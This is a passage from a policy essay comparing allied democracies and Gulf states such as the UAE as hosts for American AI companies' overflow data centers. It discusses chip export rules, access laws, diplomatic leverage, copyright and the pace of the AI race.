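But the UAE is also getting its own chips. The July export rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a license. The worry about surveillance and military use is therefore reasonable even if OpenAI keeps full control of its own computers.

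Elected governments answer to voters, who may not care much about an American company's plans. Ontario raised rates for data centers that were already running, and Norway is considering which kinds of data centers it wants. In peacetime, a monarchy that badly wants American chips might be a more predictable host. A democratic ally's advantage is greatest in a serious dispute, when a company can go to an independent court, lobby the opposition or wait for the next election.

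### Allies have access laws and leverage too

Brookings warns that a data center abroad is subject to the host country's laws, which may let that country's government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which don't always fit American interests. Brookings plans to compare countries' access powers in later papers.

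Two of America's closest intelligence partners already have strong powers of this kind. Since 2018, Australian agencies have been able to order technology companies to help them get at data, including by building new tools. In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers in response. An AI company could face similar orders for its customers' conversations. Sites abroad would also give spies and thieves more places to try to copy model weights.

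Brookings also worries about depending on allies. If a large part of the American AI industry relied on foreign sites, the hosts could use that reliance as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving the computing elsewhere would be expensive. Brookings compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it calls the analogy imperfect and doubts that AI data centers will become as concentrated. It also says Washington might have to make new security commitments to defend clusters it couldn't quickly replace.

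Canada has already shown that an ally might use this kind of leverage. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on the electricity it sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York, in response to President Trump's tariffs. It suspended the surcharge a day later, after Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum. The episode suggests that an ally will use electricity as leverage when it feels attacked, but may back down quickly when the United States can hurt it more.

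Spreading the computing across several hosts would reduce this risk. If American companies ran 100 GW in total, a host with 2 GW could threaten only 2 percent of it. A threat from a host with 20 GW would be much harder to ignore, even if the host were as close an ally as Canada.

The effect of losing a site also depends on the type of work it does. A company that loses an inference site can send its customers' requests to other sites if it has spare capacity. If it loses a 1 GW site halfway through a training run, it can restart from a saved copy of the model, but it needs another gigawatt to finish on time. Brookings concludes that none of these risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable, and that governments should ask which work can go to which country and under what conditions. (Google's charitable arm funds the Brookings project, and Google has data centers in many of these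 countries.) Asking which work can go where seems better than asking whether allies are trustworthy in general. It also suggests putting inference abroad first and being choosier about frontier training.

### The case for partnership with the Gulf

Supporters of Gulf hosting think the United States gains influence by supplying these countries rather than by refusing them. Egan argues that American leadership in computing can "crowd out China's expanding sphere of technology influence" and draw "swing states more closely into the U.S. orbit". She warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains that Washington doesn't control.

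*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the November 2025 chip approvals as a core part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called them a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership" (*US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, The National, 2025). Supporters also cite the Gulf's speed and its access to customers in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

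For the next few years, the argument about China is weaker than it sounds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that China's AI chip production was 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and would be 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Chinese companies want most of those chips themselves. If Washington had refused the UAE, China could hardly have supplied enough chips to fill a gigawatt campus there.

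China could become a real alternative later, though, and it already offers AI models that anyone can download. A country that runs American chips under American security rules may be less willing to share technology with China. Egan wants any deal to include such rules, and the Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approvals.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept much of this case. They think the United States should work with the Gulf states, which "bring important resources" to American technology, but should "take care not to over-rely on them". They object to the Gulf governments' close ties to China and their interest in using AI for surveillance and social control. They also warn of war, citing Iran's attacks on data centers in March 2026. They argue that the United States has spent heavily to bring chip factories home from one geopolitical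 hotspot, so it shouldn't move the next critical technology to another.

Gulf sites can't serve customers in East Asia or Oceania quickly enough for some uses, or satisfy laws that require companies to process data at home. These limits have little to do with overflow, because an American company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi when Virginia has no spare power doesn't need the data center to be near users in Sydney.

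The reply also leaves out how much reliance would be too much. The first phase in Abu Dhabi is 200 MW and the full plan is 5 GW, and someone could reasonably accept the first and object to the second.

### The rule that would have favored allies

Washington can influence where data centers go because it controls exports of the American chips that nearly all of them use. The Biden administration made the strongest attempt to steer data centers toward allies with the AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025. The rule introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and sorted countries into three tiers.

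The top tier consisted of 18 close allies and partners, including Canada, Australia, France and all the Nordic countries except Iceland. Chips could go there without a national cap. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier. Each would have had a basic cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, enough for a site of about 65 MW, though approved companies could have exceeded it. The bottom tier covered China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

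The rule also offered large cloud companies a general approval that limited where they could build. An American company that used it had to keep at least half its AI computing in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and the top tier combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. Such a company would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide to fill a 1 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

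This would have done almost exactly what supporters of the allied proposal want. It would have let companies put computing in the Gulf, but limited how much.

The rule was unpopular even among America's friends, some of which were in the middle tier. Poland, a NATO member, would have faced a cap. In May 2025, amid protests from allies and industry, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Egan reports that the AI agreement with the UAE that month included a plan to let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the rule's basic cap for the whole period through 2027. The approvals that followed were much smaller.

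Phillips-Robins and colleagues still favor giving coalition members better access to chips. They suggest that a version negotiated with allies might last longer than one imposed on them.

### The chip rules in late 2026

The diffusion rule remained law, though unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. The table compares how the diffusion rule and the rules that replaced it treat possible hosts.

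| Destination | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Australia, France, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark | No national cap | No license |
| Iceland | Cap | No license |
| UAE | Cap | No license for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Cap | License |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Cap | License, except for American companies that meet reporting rules |

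Allies still get better legal treatment than the UAE. Washington trusts most countries in the favored export group as whole countries, but in the UAE it approves recipients by name. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that the UAE arrangement is purely administrative, so the United States can revise it quickly at any time. The approvals for G42 and its affiliate Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies", a term the rule doesn't define.

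The short deadline gives Washington some control over Emirati companies, but it has much less effect on American ones. The eight American companies approved for the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI, face no expiry date. Any of them can now send chips to Alberta or Abu Dhabi without a license, and to Malaysia if the company meets the reporting rules. They still need a license to send chips to Saudi Arabia, but to no other host in the table.

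For the companies most likely to have overflow computing, American chip rules barely favor allies over the UAE. Power, cost and the risk of war will affect where they build more than those rules will.

The November rule also restricts who can use the chips after they arrive. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that renting out computing power over the internet generally didn't count as an export before the rule. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. Now exporters need a license to supply a data center if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

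The threshold is low, equal to roughly 750 H100 chips, which would need only about 1 MW. It applies in every country, so it covers data centers in Norway and Canada as well as in the Gulf. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. TikTok, whose parent company is in Beijing, could therefore probably use such chips in its Norwegian data center to choose videos, but the data center would need a license to provide that much computing for training a large model.

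The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export system. Nothing in the rule's summary exempts allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that tariffs on allies and American rules with sweeping effects abroad could undermine a coalition. The November rule is better justified than most such rules, because without it a host could help China get around the chip controls. But it also means that the US government sets conditions on the chips allies host.

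### The exports program and Pax Silica

The Trump administration has two other tools that could influence where data centers are built, and in both it treats the Gulf more as a partner than as a rival to allies.

The AI exports program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and software abroad. Groups of companies propose packages and target countries, and the government can help finance the proposals it chooses. The order doesn't reserve this help for democracies. The program is meant to sell American technology to foreign customers, not to find sites for computing that American companies can't power at home.

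Pax Silica is a diplomatic initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first countries to sign its declaration, in December 2025, and Qatar and the UAE joined the following month. The administration has said it will create an investment consortium to support the initiative. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step but think the administration's rhetoric suggests its plans for data centers focus largely on the Gulf. They also see few signs of how the administration would put a broader coalition into practice.

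The United States has a policy of working with allies on chips and minerals, but no policy of favoring them over the Gulf as hosts for data centers. Its 2025 National Security Strategy says the country must work with its treaty allies, whose economies add $35 trillion to America's $30 trillion. Turning that into a hosting policy would require something like the diffusion rule's location limits, or at least faster approvals for investment between allies.

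### Why allies might not want the overflow

The allied proposal assumes that Canadians and Europeans will agree to host the computing, but since 2025 they have had reasons to be wary of the United States. Trump put tariffs on Canadian goods and talked repeatedly about making Canada the 51st state. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. The eight included Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland and France, which are nearly all the proposed European hosts.

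That same week, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should work together rather than rely on the old American-led order. He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hosting an American company's overflow computing would give both the United States and that company more influence in Canada.

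American law adds to the distrust. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. A Microsoft data center near Paris is therefore subject to the access laws of both governments, and Europeans have the same worry about Washington that Brookings has about them.

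These doubts have increased demand for sovereign computing, which usually means computing that a country's own government or companies control. Egan reported in 2025 that even close allies were calling for AI computing that didn't depend on the United States. Canada's plan for 500 MW of sovereign capacity and the EU's AI Gigafactories are meant to meet this demand. Sovereign projects need the same scarce grid connections as American ones, and a government short of power may well connect the sovereign projects first.

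Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allied worries about American reliability "understandable" but argue that American technology, capital and leadership remain "indispensable". They think coalitions without the United States would either be too small to compete with China or push democracies into unequal partnerships with governments that don't share their principles. France already has a joint data center project with the UAE, and in November 2025 the UAE promised to invest C$70 billion in Canada.

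But in that last example, Canada and France don't seem to see a sharp choice between democratic and Gulf partners, so Washington may find it hard to build a coalition that depends on that choice.

An ally's strongest reason to accept is what it would get in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect hosts to gain tax revenue, which could matter a great deal if AI shifts income from workers to companies. A country without data centers might also face higher prices from foreign suppliers or lose access to AI in a crisis. Hosting improves its position somewhat, because it can bargain with a company that has buildings there.

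Hosting a foreign-owned data center doesn't guarantee that a country can use it. If the US government told an American company to stop serving Canadian customers, a campus in Alberta could keep drawing Canadian electricity while customers elsewhere used its chips. A host that worries about this should probably ask for a guaranteed share of the computing, as Australia has started to do for its start-ups and researchers. American companies could probably spare that share, but each megawatt they give up is one less for overflow computing.

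### Copyright and data laws

Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that copyright law may make frontier training difficult in some countries. Pretraining requires copying huge amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted, and courts generally apply the law of the country where the copying happens.

Copyright law in the proposed hosts is not especially favorable to AI training. The EU has an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining, but copyright owners can opt out. Australia's government said in October 2025 that it wouldn't create such an exception. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in 2024 for using their articles. American law is unsettled too, but training abroad exposes an American company to a second set of lawsuits.

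In a British case in 2025, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A company could reasonably decide to train its models elsewhere and use its British data centers only to run them.

Copyright is much less of an obstacle to moving reinforcement learning and inference abroad than to moving pretraining, because they usually involve far less copying of other people's works. An American company would want legal advice before leasing a gigawatt of capacity in Australia or France for pretraining.

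Many countries' privacy and data laws require companies to process some kinds of data locally, which gives AI companies a reason to build there. Europe's rules might bring an American company to Sweden or France to serve European hospitals and banks. But its data centers would serve local demand, leaving less power for overflow computing.

### Whether more hosts would speed up the AI race

People who think AI is advancing too fast have a more basic objection, that finding more places to build data centers will mean more data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that they want "a shift in relative progress" toward democracies, not a faster buildout overall. They argue that a close race pressures democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear lead over authoritarian countries would reduce that pressure.

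The proposal could either move AI computing or increase it, depending on what limits the buildout. If companies can't get enough chips, a chip sent to Finland is one that doesn't go to Abu Dhabi or Texas, so the total stays the same. If they have chips but lack the power to run them, a new site in Finland adds to the total.

The case for overflow hosting assumes that power is the limit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his company's biggest problem was power, not too many chips. They also recommend quicker permits, more flexible grids and more production of transformers, all of which would let companies build more. These measures would probably increase the overall pace.

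Allied governments could come closer to purely shifting computing, rather than adding to the total, by combining new sites at home with limits on chips elsewhere, like those the diffusion rule would have imposed. Even then, the safety benefit is uncertain, because the companies looking for overflow computing are mostly American and compete mainly with one another. A bigger lead over China may not make any of them more careful.
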